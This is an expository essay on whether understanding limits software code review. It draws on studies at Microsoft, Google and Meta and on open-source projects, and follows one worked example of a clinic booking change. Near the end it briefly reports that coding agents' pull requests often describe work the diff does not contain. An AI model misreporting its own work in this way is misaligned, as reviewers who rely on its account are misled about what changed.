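# Understanding as the Main Bottleneck in Software Code Review

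## What code review is and what a reviewer has to understand

Code review means having someone other than the author examine a change to a program's source code, usually before the change goes into use. It has become the norm in companies and open-source projects, as Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues noted in *Modern Code Review* (2018), a study of the practice at Google. Teams hope it will catch defects, keep the code readable and make sure that more than one person knows each part of it. One of Google's first employees told the researchers that the company introduced review mainly to make developers write code that other developers could understand.

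A reviewer ends by approving the change or asking for more work. Approving a change sensibly seems to require understanding it. Much research, and much argument among programmers, is about how well reviewers understand changes and how well they need to.

### One change, from submission to merge

Take a clinic whose patients book appointments on a website. Ines, a programmer there, wants the site to stop offering appointments that begin in less than two hours. She edits her own copy of the code and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge her edit into the version that everyone shares. (The author could also be a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and repairs code over many steps.) Her description reads: "Hide slots that start within two hours. Fixes ticket 212." Below it the review tool shows the diff, a display of the lines that the change removes, marked with a minus,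 and the lines that it adds, marked with a plus:

```
  def free_slots(doctor, day):
      slots = calendar.open_slots(doctor, day)
-     return slots
+     earliest = now() + hours(2)
+     return [s for s in slots if s.start >= earliest]
```

The function `free_slots` used to return every open appointment in a doctor's calendar for the day. Now it returns only those that start at least two hours after the current time.

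Submitting the pull request sets off the automated tests, small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Ines has added a test of her own, which checks that an appointment one hour away no longer appears on the website. Everything passes. (At Google a failed check of this kind blocks the change unless the developer explicitly overrides it.)

Karl, a colleague, reviews the change. He reads the description and the diff, then comments on the line containing the "2", asking whether the number could go into the settings file so that the clinic can change it without a programmer. Ines agrees and uploads a new version. Karl reads the new lines and presses "Approve", and Ines merges the change. Most reviews are about this short. Sadowski and colleagues found that over 80% of changes at Google went through at most one round of comments and fixes. Ines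 submitted her change at noon on Monday and merged it at noon on Tuesday, and Karl spent twelve minutes of that time reading.

### What modern review dropped from the formal inspection

Karl worked alone, at a time of his choosing, with no instructions on how to read. His kind of review descends from a method that left much less to the reviewer. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the inspections that Fagan had helped to establish at IBM. They had five operations: overview, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up. A good team had four people: a moderator (preferably from an unrelated project), the designer, the coder and a tester. During preparation, each of them studied the documents alone to understand the design, "its intent and logic". Then they met, for no more than two hours at a time. In a design inspection, a "reader",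 usually the coder, paraphrased the design aloud, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once. Because the reader was normally not the designer, the others had a fair chance of hearing a misunderstanding. The team began looking for errors only after that: "Now that the design is understood, the objective is to find errors."

Fagan reported that inspections of one program at the insurer Aetna caught 82% of all the errors found in it up to six months after release. That is a single project by two programmers, and Fagan was advocating the method. Inspections also took a lot of time. For systems programming, Fagan put the whole process at 90 to 100 person-hours with a team of four. According to Communications of the ACM, Bruce Hungerford surveyed the literature in 1997 and found studies in which meetings delayed projects by two weeks on average.

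Lighter review practices, without scheduled preparation, meetings or assigned roles, spread once software let people read and comment from their own desks. In their 2013 study of Microsoft, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird defined modern code review as informal, tool-based and regular. Sadowski and colleagues add that it is asynchronous, meaning that author and reviewer need not work at the same time, and that it deals with individual changes rather than finished pieces of software. In the nine million Google changes they analysed, the median change modified 24 lines and had one reviewer.

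Much of the change from inspection to modern review was clearly a gain, since few teams could spend a hundred hours on two new lines of code. But inspections set aside time for understanding the code and required one person to demonstrate some of that understanding aloud. In modern review, however much reviewers try to understand the code, they do so in private.

### What the change does, why, and what else it affects

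On Wednesday a receptionist at the clinic calls. Receptionists have their own screen for booking urgent walk-in patients, and since Tuesday it has shown no free appointments within the next two hours. The screen gets its list from `free_slots`.

Karl understood what the change does, which is one level of change understanding. His comment showed that he had read the relevant line, and he could have said exactly which appointments the function would return.

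Karl did not know why Ines had made the change, because the description gave no reason and he never opened ticket 212. According to the ticket, the tablets on which doctors see their day's patients refresh only every two hours, so doctors were missing people who had booked since the last refresh. Without this information, Karl could not tell whether two hours was the right figure or a guess, or whether refreshing the tablets more often would have been a better fix. It also made his one suggestion doubtful, because if a manager now lowers the setting to one hour, doctors will miss patients again. The "why" of a change has several parts. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026) uses a taxonomy of fifteen components, including the need behind a change, its goal, the alternatives that developers considered and the validation for the chosen solution.

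Karl also did not know that the change affects the reception screen, which neither the diff nor the description mentions and no test covers. To find out, he would have had to search the rest of the code for calls to `free_slots` or already know how reception works. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) also concludes, from earlier studies of reviewers' questions, that understanding a change depends on knowledge the change does not contain.

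Research on what reviewers want to know supports this division fairly well, though no study uses exactly the same one. In *Information Needs in Code Review*, Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026) compared the findings of several earlier studies and grouped a change's behaviour, its rationale and the surrounding code under "understanding the change". They put its impact on other code under "judging the solution", but this matters little in practice because a reviewer cannot judge an effect without knowing of it. In *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) observed ten experienced reviewers carrying out 25 real reviews. They describe a reviewer's mental model as having three layers: the goal of the change, its implementation, and the links between the two. They argue that reviewers build this model by extending what they already know about the whole system.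 Reviewers would have to rely largely on that existing knowledge to recognise side effects.

It is less clear which level is hardest to reach. In *How Do Software Engineers Understand Code Changes*, Tao, Dang and colleagues (2012) surveyed 180 people at Microsoft, who rated the rationale as the most important thing to know about a change and one of the easiest to find out. They had more difficulty determining the risk to other components ("does this change break any code elsewhere?"). Yet a senior developer at the same company told Bacchelli and Bird that the reason for a change was the hardest thing to understand. The two findings are probably compatible, because Tao and colleagues say the rationale is easy to get provided that the author has written an informative description. Otherwise, reviewers look for it elsewhere. In *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025), many participants opened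 the original ticket to find out what the author intended, and the reviewers observed by Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues consulted a ticket in 11 of 25 reviews.

A good description helps less with the third level. Ines could have told Karl in one sentence why she had made her change, but she could not have told him about the reception screen, because she had not thought of it either.

### Three claims in the word "bottleneck"

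People who call understanding the bottleneck of code review may mean any of three things:

- **Effort.** Most of a reviewer's work goes into understanding the change, and much less into judging it or writing comments.
- **Defects.** Reviewers miss faults because they do not understand the change well enough, and would find more if they understood more.
- **Speed.** Changes wait to be merged because reviewers cannot understand them any faster.

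A tester at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird that understanding takes most of the reviewing time, which is a claim about effort. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) uses "bottleneck" to mean that AI can write code faster than people can review it. This claim about speed doesn't imply that understanding is the cause, because review can be slow for other reasons, such as reviewers having other work to do.

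One of these claims can be true of a review when another is false. Suppose that Karl spent ten of his twelve minutes working out what the new lines do. The effort claim then holds, but the speed claim fails, because the pull request spent nearly all of its twenty-four hours waiting for Karl to get to it or for Ines to answer him. Understanding the code instantly would have saved only ten minutes. The defect claim holds, because knowing about the reception screen would have exposed the fault. It would not hold if the clinic had an automated test of that screen that failed before Karl opened the page, since the fault would then be caught without his knowing about the screen. If Karl instead spent the twelve minutes on variable names, the effort claim would fail because he spent almost no effort on understanding, but the defect claim would still hold because he would miss the fault for lack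 of understanding.

So each of these claims needs its own evidence. Timing reviewers, or asking them what they find difficult, provides evidence about effort. Testing the defect claim requires comparing what reviewers find when they understand a change well with what they find when they understand it badly. Testing the speed claim requires records of how long changes wait and what they wait for.

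Figures on review time at Google and Microsoft don't separate the time reviewers spent understanding code from the time they spent typing, and they don't count missed defects. Sadowski and colleagues estimated from tool logs that Google developers spent a median of 2.6 hours a week reviewing. The median developer reviewed four changes a week, which gives a crude estimate of forty minutes per change. The median review took just under four hours from start to finish, so even at a company with quick reviews, most of the elapsed time was probably not spent reading. An earlier study of three Microsoft projects found medians between 14.7 and 19.8 hours. Sadowski and colleagues attributed Google's shorter times to its review culture, its small changes and its habit of using a single reviewer, and nothing in their data suggests that Google's engineers understand code four times as fast.

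### What an approval records

When Karl pressed "Approve", the tool stored a short record. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*, the technical reference for programs that read and write reviews on that code-hosting site, such a record mainly holds the reviewer's user name, the state "APPROVED", the time, an identifier for the exact version of the code, and a text. A reviewer who requests changes or only comments has to supply the text, but one who approves can leave it empty. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* describes an approval as a signal that the changes are ready to merge, but the record has no field for what the reviewer read or understood before reaching that verdict.

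Suppose Ines submits a corrected version that leaves the reception screen alone, and any of three colleagues might review it. One would read the ticket and check every use of the function. Another would read only the diff. The third would see that the tests had passed and trust Ines. All three would approve, and their review records would differ only in the name and the time. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues saw the same range among people with a reputation for reviewing well. Some aimed for a complete understanding, some looked only at particular aspects or parts of a change, and some settled for a superficial understanding and relied on outside signs such as passing tests or the expertise of other reviewers.

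Other traces in the review tool are only weak evidence that a reviewer understood the change. The time between submission and approval includes breaks and interruptions, and a quick review can still be competent. One of the observed reviewers read the code without stopping to think because she vetted every change to that project and knew it thoroughly. GitHub's *Giving reviews* explains that reviewers can mark each file as "Viewed" and see a progress bar, but this tracks how much of the change they have covered, and they can mark a file without reading it. Written comments are better evidence, but they may cover only a small part of the change. Karl's comment, for example, proved that he had read one line and knew what it did.

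A review does not show whether the reviewer understood the change, so researchers who want to know have to ask. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) reports a controlled experiment in which each participant answered a separate set of questions about the rationale of the change.

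## The view that understanding is what limits review

According to one view of code review, reviewers miss serious faults mainly because they know too little about the change and the system around it, even when they read every line. Helping them understand more would therefore achieve more than telling them to read carefully. Bacchelli and Bird make the fullest case for this view in their 2013 study of Microsoft, where they call understanding "the key aspect of code reviewing". Research on other engineers at Microsoft and on open-source projects supports parts of their argument and complicates others.

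### Observing, counting and asking at Microsoft

Bacchelli and Bird wanted to find out why people at Microsoft reviewed code, what the reviews produced and what made them difficult. They began without a hypothesis. The people they studied used CodeFlow, a review tool that more than 40,000 Microsoft developers had worked with.

Bacchelli and Bird drew up a first list of reasons for reviewing code from the transcripts of interviews that an outside firm had conducted for Microsoft with 23 people. They then wrote to 100 randomly chosen people who had each approved between 50 and 250 changes, and asked for half an hour's notice before the next review. Seventeen people from 16 product teams took part, ten developers or architects and seven testers. Each carried out a real review while one researcher watched, and then gave an interview. The researchers asked participants to think of the observer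 as a newcomer to the team, and most participants explained what they were doing without further prompting. Bacchelli and Bird then split the transcripts into 1,047 statements and sorted these into themes, which they had not fixed in advance.

They sorted written comments by the same method. They drew 200 discussion threads at random from CodeFlow's records, each with at least two comments, for a total of 570 comments. Finally, they sent out two surveys to check their results on more people. One went to 600 managers and mainly asked an open question about why their teams reviewed code; 165 replied. The other went to 2,000 programmers who approved at least one change a week on average, and 873 answered its 18 mostly multiple-choice questions.

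### What programmers wanted and what they wrote

Most of these people wanted review to find defects. Among the programmers, 383 (44%) ranked this as their first reason for reviewing, and another third ranked it second or third. Code improvement was first for 337 (39%). By this Bacchelli and Bird meant making code more readable or consistent, or removing unused parts, without correcting any error. (First places for the six main reasons add up to 1,066, more than the number of respondents, so either some people put several reasons first or the figures contain a mistake.) Almost all the managers mentioned defects too, and 44% gave them as the main reason. They hoped review would catch small errors in the logic as well as errors in the design.

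In the comments, however, code improvements were the largest group, with 165 comments (29%) split almost evenly among better coding practices, unnecessary code and readability. The second largest group, understanding, contained reviewers' questions and doubts about a change, along with the authors' answers. Defects came fourth out of nine groups, with 78 comments (14%). Of those, 65 were about logical slips such as a wrong condition, while only six raised a high-level problem and five a security problem.

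Bacchelli and Bird would have counted Karl's suggestion about the settings file as a code improvement. The broken reception screen would not have appeared in their sample, because nobody commented on it.

### From shallow comments to missing understanding

People who wanted code review to find defects wrote little about defects in their reviews. Bacchelli and Bird first considered whether the sample might have been too small, the changes might have contained few real defects, or programmers might have counted untidy code as defective. They rejected these explanations largely because their interviews suggested that reviewers were missing real defects. A senior developer with more than nine years at the company had seen quite a few reviews in which someone commented on the formatting and missed a security problem or a flaw in the data model. Other interviewees admitted that they looked only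 for obvious bugs in code that was not their own.

Bacchelli and Bird's own explanation can be set out in five steps:

1. Programmers and managers want review to find defects, including deep ones.
2. Reviewers write few comments about defects, and most of those concern small slips.
3. Finding defects takes more understanding of a change than anything else reviewers try to do, and much more than improving the code does.
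4. Reviewers often lack that understanding.
5. They therefore comment on what they can judge without it, and miss the deeper faults.

The comment counts are the evidence for the second step. For the third, the researchers asked the programmers to rate, on a four-point scale, how much understanding each aim of review required. The programmers rated finding defects highest, followed by proposing alternative solutions, and rated both clearly above the other aims.

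The fourth step comes mainly from the interviews. Bacchelli and Bird had not planned to ask about understanding, but many interviewees named it as their main challenge, and no other difficulty emerged as clearly. Some complained about scheduling or lack of time, but the researchers reported that they could always trace these complaints back to the work of understanding the change. This weakens the rival explanation that reviewers are simply too busy, because if most of their time goes into understanding changes, a lack of time is mostly a lack of time to understand them.

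The best support for the argument as a whole comes from comparing familiar and unfamiliar code. Of the programmers surveyed, 798 (91%) said they took longer to review files they did not know. They explained that they first had to learn what the files were for and what other code assumed about them, which for a small change could mean reading far more code than the change contained. And 716 (82%) said reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they described as deeper, more detailed and more likely to expose subtle defects. One developer wrote that reviewing unknown code takes a lot longer, "but even then understanding isn't very deep".

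This comparison matters because a developer who reviews a familiar file one day and an unfamiliar one the next has the same tool, the same employer and roughly the same workload. If people wrote shallow comments only because they are easy, they should write them on familiar files as well. The comparison also fits the kind of defect that reviewers did report. Anyone who can program may spot a wrong condition in the diff, but a reviewer has to know the clinic's system to see that a correct condition will empty the receptionists' screen.

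### What the Microsoft study left unmeasured

All of this evidence is what people said or wrote in comments. Bacchelli and Bird did not test whether reviewers understood a change, or count how often people approved changes without understanding them.

The comparison between familiar and unfamiliar files therefore rests on impressions, and it also mixes understanding with ownership. People usually know a file well because they wrote it or have to maintain it, so they will suffer if a colleague breaks it, and colleagues expect them to object. The developer who found unknown code hard to understand deeply added that with familiar code "I can be more insistent on it", which describes standing in the team as much as knowledge. Some interviewees also suspected that reviewers commented on style to avoid spending time on a proper review. Such a reviewer might understand the code better after trying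 harder, but unwillingness to try would then be the first limit on the review.

Comment counts have a different weakness. The 14% is a share of comments and does not show what share of the defects reviewers caught. Suppose ten out of a hundred changes contain a serious fault, and reviewers catch nine of the ten and write 55 other comments about names, unused lines and the like. Defects then account for 14% of the comments, although reviewers caught 90% of the faults. If ninety of the changes had contained a fault and reviewers had caught the same nine, defects would still account for 14% of the comments, but reviewers would have missed 90% of the faults. Bacchelli and Bird did not find out how many faults the changes contained, so their count cannot distinguish between these cases.

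The choice of threads also affected the counts, probably making understanding look more frequent than it was. A reviewer's question and the author's answer make a thread of two comments, and both went into the understanding group. A remark that the author acted on without replying makes a thread of one, which could not enter the sample. But reviewers often asked questions in person, and those conversations left no comments. It is hard to know which effect was larger.

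*The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents supersede human inspection, cites the same counts as evidence that finding defects is not what reviewers do most reliably. The counts are compatible with both this conclusion and Bacchelli and Bird's, because they record what reviewers wrote but not why they wrote it.

The study establishes that reviewers at Microsoft found understanding to be the hard part of the job, because they raised it without being asked and hundreds more gave answers consistent with this. It makes a plausible case that a lack of understanding causes reviewers to miss defects, but doesn't include the direct comparison that would test this.

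Bacchelli and Bird also suggested that reviews may uncover more defects in small projects, or in teams whose members all know the whole system, because the reviewers may already understand enough. They did not test this prediction.

### What engineers struggle to find out about a change

Bacchelli and Bird mostly treated understanding as a single thing that reviewers have more or less of. A year earlier, Tao and colleagues had asked Microsoft engineers exactly what they needed to know about a change and which of that information was hard to get. They reviewed more than 180 research articles and listed 15 questions someone might ask about a change. In December 2011 they sent a survey to 1,279 randomly selected employees. The 180 who answered were 99 developers, 56 testers and 25 program managers, with an average of nine years at the company. Afterwards, 23 of them explained their answers by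 email.

Of the 180 respondents, 121 (67%) named reviewing a colleague's code among the situations in which they most often needed to understand a change. This was the most common answer, ahead of fixing bugs (56%) and developing new features (49%). More than a third of respondents had to understand changes several times a day.

Respondents rated each question from 0 to 3 for importance and again for the difficulty of answering it. Five questions scored above 2 for importance:

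- why someone made the change
- whether it is complete
- whether it is correct
- whether it harms the design
- whether it breaks code elsewhere

The hardest question was whether other places in the code need a similar change. It just missed that list, with an importance of 1.94. The next hardest questions were whether the change breaks code elsewhere, how it alters the program's behaviour when it runs, and whether it is complete. Only the question about breaking other code scored above 2 for both importance and difficulty.

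Three of the four hardest questions are about code that the diff does not show. This strengthens Bacchelli and Bird's explanation, because it links a specific gap in reviewers' knowledge to a specific kind of fault they would miss. But engineers rated the reason for a change as fairly easy to find out, so a general claim that reviewers don't understand changes would be too broad, at least for changes with good descriptions.

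In the emails, 15 of the 23 engineers fully agreed that knowing whether a change breaks anything else was important and difficult, and three more agreed that it was important but said it could sometimes be easy. They had two main ways of finding out. One was to run the automated tests, which are slow in large systems and only reveal a fault if somebody has written a test that covers it. The other was to look up every place that uses the changed code and work out what would happen there, but a widely used function may have too many callers to check, and other components may depend on undocumented assumptions. Even after doing all this, one engineer's confidence in a change was "not as high as I would like".

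Engineers also often submitted several bug fixes together, or mixed a fix with some tidying. Readers then had to work out which lines served which purpose, which the engineers described as difficult and error-prone. They did not want to forbid the practice, which one of them defended as more productive, but they asked for a tool that would split such changes automatically.

Tao and colleagues measured how difficult engineers felt each question was to answer, and those feelings can mislead. An engineer who reads "Hide slots that start within two hours" may wrongly think the reason for the change is obvious. About 16% of the people they could reach responded, and the ratings cover any task that requires understanding a change, including fixing bugs and writing tests. Still, the engineers had little reason to exaggerate the difficulty of one question more than another, so the ranking is probably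 more reliable than the scores.

### Questions that reviewers ask in open-source projects

Engineers at Microsoft could walk over to the author's desk with questions, but contributors to open-source projects often live on different continents and have to put many of theirs in writing, where researchers can read them. For *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review* (2018), Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues collected 900 discussions that began with a reviewer's question, 300 each from Android, OpenStack (software for running cloud services) and Qt (a toolkit for building applications). Two of the researchers developed a set of categories on the OpenStack discussions, and these also fitted the other two projects without additions. A third then classified all 900 discussions independently and disagreed in only six cases.

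Pascarella and colleagues found seven things that reviewers wanted to know. Reviewers asked most often, by far, whether an alternative solution would work. Their second most common question was whether they had understood the change correctly, and their third was the reason for it. They asked less often about the surrounding code, whether part of the change was necessary, or who had the expertise to help, and least often whether the author could split the change. Because correct understanding ranked second, Pascarella and colleagues took their study as confirming Bacchelli and Bird's result. The confirmation is not entirely independent, since Bacchelli worked on both studies, but the projects and the method were new.

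That alternative solutions ranked first fits this view less well. Programmers at Microsoft had said that proposing alternatives took almost as much understanding as finding defects. If reviewers in three large projects did it more than anything else, many of them presumably understood a good deal. But some of their questions were modest suggestions that required little knowledge of the rest of the system. In one example, the reviewer asks whether some code could move out of a loop. Code authors often carried out such suggestions without replying, so the Microsoft sample, which required at least two comments, would have missed many such exchanges.

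Pascarella and colleagues also interviewed four experienced reviewers from the three projects and held a group discussion with three employees of a company that assesses software quality. All seven recognised the questions, but the company's employees said that questions about correct understanding were uncommon among them. They evidently had the same need but met it in conversation. One explained that if he didn't understand something, he went to the colleague who had written it, since they all sat in the same office.

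One of the interviews weakens the argument from shallow comments. An Android reviewer sometimes accepted a bug fix without mentioning a better solution he had seen, because authors often had no time to rework their changes and the project had to move forward. A researcher counting comments could easily mistake his silence for a lack of understanding. Other reviewers also write less than they could because they choose from the start to check only part of a change.

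Studies of reviewers' questions may understate how much understanding is missing, because reviewers can't ask about gaps they don't notice. Karl never asked about the reception screen because he didn't know there was anything to ask. *An Exploratory Study on Confusion in Code Reviews* (Ebert, Castor and colleagues, 2021) cites Armour's classification of ignorance, which distinguishes lacking a piece of knowledge from being unaware that one lacks it. The second kind is probably more dangerous, because reviewers who don't notice a gap have no reason to withhold approval.

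### What confusion does to a review

Pascarella and colleagues recorded what reviewers asked, but not what happened when reviewers still did not understand. Ebert, Castor and colleagues investigated this in *Confusion in Code Reviews*. They defined confusion broadly, as being uncertain about anything or unable to understand something. They surveyed developers in three rounds, first by emailing people who had worked on Android and then through Facebook and Twitter, and received 54 usable answers. They also analysed 307 Android review comments that researchers had earlier marked as expressing confusion.

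About 41% of the respondents who answered the question felt confused at least half the time when they reviewed changes, and only 10% never did. When their own changes were under review, 12% felt confused that often. Experienced reviewers did not report significantly less confusion, though with so few respondents the test could have missed a real difference.

The researchers sorted the survey answers and comments into 30 reasons for confusion, 14 effects and 13 ways of coping. The most frequent of each, with the number of times they came up, were:

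| Reasons (507 mentions) | Effects (98 mentions) | Ways of coping (116 mentions) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rationale: 66 | Delay: 31 | Asking for information: 36 |
| Doubts about qualities such as readability or speed: 49 | Lower review quality: 11 | Getting to know the existing code: 28 |
| Unfamiliar existing code: 47 | Additional discussion: 11 | Talking outside the review tool: 12 |
| Lack of programming skills: 40 | Less confidence: 10 | Giving or accepting suggestions: 10 |
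| Uncertainty about how the system behaves: 37 | Blind approval: 8 | Resolving disagreements: 6 |

Missing rationale is the top reason, as one would expect where descriptions are poor. Unfamiliar code also ranks high, as it did in Bacchelli and Bird's surveys.

The effects are the findings most relevant to the view that understanding limits review. Eight mentions concerned people who approved a change without understanding it. One respondent called this "Blindly approve the change and hope your coworker knows what they're doing", and considered it the worst possible reaction because it lets serious bugs reach users. Another listed it as a way of coping. So some reviewers openly say that they approve changes they don't understand. Bacchelli and Bird had not examined this link between failing to understand a change and approving it.

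These answers do not show how common the practice is, and confusion often had other results. Some reviewers rejected changes that confused them, reasoning that good code usually isn't confusing. This may annoy the author, but it keeps faults out. One respondent said confusion had occasionally led to a better solution. Respondents mentioned delay almost four times as often as blind approval. If that pattern holds more widely, poor understanding slows teams down more often than it lets defects through, and the evidence supports the speed claim at least as well as the defect claim.

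The 41% is not a reliable estimate for reviewers in general. The first round of the survey went to 4,645 addresses and produced 17 usable answers, and people who are often confused may be more willing to answer a survey about confusion. The broad definition of confusion also raises the figure, because it includes doubts about whether a solution is fast or readable enough, which a reviewer can have while understanding the code.

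### How reviewers fill the gap

Reviewers who notice that they don't understand a change can try to learn more about it, so they may know much less when they open it than when they approve it. They usually start with the author's description, but authors do not always write an informative one. Tao and colleagues cite research on five large open-source projects in which, on average, only 67% of changes had a message that accurately described them. One engineer in their study had puzzled over a change labelled "refactor code" (rearranging code without altering what it does) that in fact did much more. A Qt reviewer told Pascarella and colleagues about descriptions that had nothing in common with the code.

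Reviewers who know the files well need descriptions less. Bacchelli and Bird observed that they often skipped the text and went straight to the code they owned. Others look for a useful place to start. A participant in the group discussion held by Pascarella and colleagues read the tests to get more context, since tests show what the author expects the code to do. *Not One to Rule Them All* (Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of such strategies in 23,241 pull requests on GitHub, where the review page lists files alphabetically. In 44.6% of them, the reviewer's comments departed from that order. Among those with both tests and other code, 29% of reviewers commented on the tests first. This is only weak evidence that reviewers chose an order to help them understand, because jumping between files at random would also break the alphabetical order, and people may not read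 files in the order they comment on them.

Some reviewers run the changed code. One of the engineers who wrote to Tao and colleagues sometimes had to step through a program in a debugger, a tool that pauses a program for inspection, to see how a change affected the functions that used the changed code. If Karl had opened the reception screen with Ines's change in place, he would have seen the fault within seconds, but he would have needed a reason to open it. Review tools gave little help with this. In 2013 they offered a coloured diff and a place for comments, and engineers had already asked Tao and colleagues for a way to look up every use of a changed function from within the diff.

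When reading and running the code were not enough, reviewers at Microsoft asked the author. They sent emails, and Bacchelli and Bird report that reviewers went to talk in person 20% to 40% of the time. Most of these conversations cleared up something the reviewer had not understood. This makes the argument from comments harder to assess, because a reviewer who wrote only a remark about formatting may have spent ten minutes at the author's desk first. Reviewers' willingness to leave the tool and interrupt a colleague also shows how much they valued understanding.

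Open-source reviewers use chat and email for the same purpose, or ask in the review itself and wait. In the discussions that Pascarella and colleagues studied, about 18% of questions received no answer. When someone did reply, the median wait was about five hours for most kinds of question, and seven for questions about alternatives or about whether something was necessary. The researchers attributed the wait partly to time zones. Five hours is longer than the median time for an entire review at Google, where the author is at work and expects to be asked.

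Bacchelli and Bird therefore advised authors to give reviewers context and to invite people who already know the code, and they advised teams to make it easy to talk. They noted that if the author is the only person who knows the code, nobody else is qualified to review it, and the team has to spread that knowledge first. Ebert and colleagues surveyed another 62 developers to identify the five most frequently experienced causes of confusion, then searched the research literature for remedies. They found 19 proposed solutions in 38 articles.

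Much of this depends on the author knowing why the change looks as it does. If a coding agent wrote the change, the person who submits it may be unable to explain it. Estes and colleagues took the seven needs found by Pascarella and colleagues, added four more, and compared them with research on agent-written changes. They found that five of the eleven had become harder to meet: whether the change is necessary, whether it should be split, what checks support it, whether the description matches the code, and what part AI played in writing the change. In one collection of 23,247 agent-written pull requests, the most common mismatch between description and code was that the description included work the diff did not contain.

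Estes and colleagues propose replacing some of the missing conversation with extracts from the agent's trajectory, the log of what it read, changed and ran. For each function the agent edited, for example, a short summary could show the reviewer whether the agent had searched for other uses of it and how many it had opened. If an agent had written the clinic's change, such a summary might have led Karl to check the reception screen. The researchers judge that the log fully answers only the question of where the code came from. It partly answers most of the others, but cannot identify a colleague with the expertise to help. They have not yet tested the summaries on reviewers, but they plan an experiment to measure how well reviewers understand each change and how often they approve incorrect ones.

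## The view that time is the limit and partial understanding can be enough

Unlike Bacchelli and Bird, many programmers say their trouble with code review is that changes wait too long because reviewers are busy with other work. Some also say a reviewer may properly approve a change without understanding all of it, as long as tests, the author or another reviewer cover the rest. People can hold either opinion without the other. A strict team lead, for example, may want reviewers to understand every line and still believe most changes are late because nobody has opened them.

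### What programmers complain about most

Greiler, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Appendix to Code Reviewing in the Trenches*, describe a later study at Microsoft. They spent about a week with each of four teams, interviewed 18 developers and then ran a survey that 911 people answered. Respondents ranked the challenges they faced in code review, and the researchers gave each challenge a score in which higher ranks counted for more. These were the top eight of thirteen:

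| Challenge | Score |
|---|---|
| Receiving feedback in a timely manner | 1,944 |
| Size of the review | 1,406 |
| Managing time constraints | 1,250 |
| Understanding the code's purpose | 1,243 |
| Understanding the motivation for the change | 962 |
| Getting insightful feedback | 917 |
| Disputing minor issues while overlooking serious ones | 883 |
| Understanding how the author implemented the change | 687 |

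One developer described waiting for feedback as sending out a change, reminding the reviewers about a day later, and knocking on their office door half a day after that.

Time's lead over understanding looks large partly because the list splits understanding into three entries. Their scores add up to 2,892, against 3,194 for the two entries about time. Adding scores is crude, since one person could rank several related entries, but it shows how much the order depends on the way the researchers divided the list. The ranking also combines code authors' problems, such as waiting for feedback, with reviewers' problems. Among the reviewers' problems, size, time and understanding the code's purpose scored about the same, and size is partly a problem of understanding. A team lead who had received a huge change said "it's really hard to see what's happening".

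Kudrjavets and Rastogi (2023) make a fuller case for speed in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?*. They surveyed 39 programmers from industry and 36 from open-source projects. Of the 65 who ranked the stages of a review by how important it was to shorten them, 32 put the time from submission to merge first, 19 the time to the first response, and 12 the time to acceptance.

The researchers also asked how to make reviews faster, and sorted the 47 replies under seven labels. The most frequent were the development process (16), infrastructure such as automated tests (15), coordination and scheduling (13) and response time (12). No label was about understanding the change, although five replies were about the size of changes, and smaller changes are usually easier to understand. Several people wanted time set aside for reviewing in their calendars. One thought the limiting factor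 was whether "reviewers are willing to spend the time".

Kudrjavets and Rastogi recommend that experienced teams sometimes merge a change first and review it later, a practice called commit-then-review. In their survey, 64% of the industry group and 48% of the open-source group thought this would speed up their work. Respondents wanted reviews sooner, but more than 90% of each group opposed abolishing them, and nobody in the open-source group would give up security for speed.

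Because the survey was about speed, respondents can be expected to talk about speed. The researchers also recruited partly through their own professional contacts, and they acknowledge that respondents may share the researchers' views. The survey is therefore better evidence of what frustrates programmers about slow reviews than of whether slowness is the most serious problem with review.

### Whether a lack of time is a lack of understanding

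Bacchelli and Bird reply that complaints about time stem from the work of understanding. This is convincing when the complaint comes from a reviewer, because anything that helped reviewers understand changes faster would also save them time.

The reply works less well for an author whose change nobody has opened yet. Ines's change took a day to merge, but Karl spent only twelve minutes reading it, so it would hardly have helped her if he had understood it faster.

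The difficulty of understanding changes could still cause some of the waiting indirectly, if reviewers put off changes that look hard. Sadowski and colleagues found that the median wait for a first response at Google was under an hour for small changes and about five hours for very large ones. This difference could arise because reviewers put off large changes, or because they open them promptly but take longer to read them.

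Better evidence comes from experiments that shorten the wait for review without explaining the code to anyone. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports three randomised trials at Meta, where authors can ask a whole team for a review without naming anyone. The researchers suspected a bystander effect, in which people are slow to act because no individual is responsible. In a trial with 12,500 authors, the system randomly picked one of the top three recommended reviewers when an author asked only a team. Time in review fell by 11.6%, and the researchers found no sign that reviewers were rushing.

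Perhaps the system picked people who knew the code better than whoever would have volunteered. But in another of the trials, covering 82,000 changes, a more accurate system for recommending reviewers made no difference to the time in review. Kudrjavets and Rastogi cite a larger effect at Microsoft, where a bot that reminded people about stalled reviews, which doesn't make the code any easier to understand, cut the time to complete them by 60% across 8,500 pull requests.

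The evidence that workload causes delays is more mixed. In Meta's remaining trial, with 28,000 authors, the system favoured reviewers with less work, and reviews became no faster. When it recommended someone who was free but knew too little about the code, authors tended to look further down the list for someone more experienced, evidently preferring understanding to availability. Rigby and colleagues also cite a similar system at Microsoft that made reviews 14% to 21% faster, and one at Ericsson that made no difference. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), drawing on earlier studies, lists workload and familiarity with the code among the strongest influences on how long reviews take and how good they are.

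So Bacchelli and Bird are probably right about reviewers who feel short of time, but much of the delay that authors complain about is time when nobody is reading the change. This supports only the version of the speed claim that doesn't involve understanding. The trials at Meta have little bearing on missed defects, because they measured how long reviews took and not what reviewers overlooked. If Karl had reviewed Ines's change at five past twelve on Monday, he would still have missed the defect, and the reception screen would have broken a day earlier.

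### How much experienced reviewers try to understand

Official advice leaves little room for partial understanding. Google's review guide, in the copy that Advinans hosts, tells reviewers to look at every line assigned to them and at least be sure they "understand what all the code is doing". Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance* also tells them to read every changed line.

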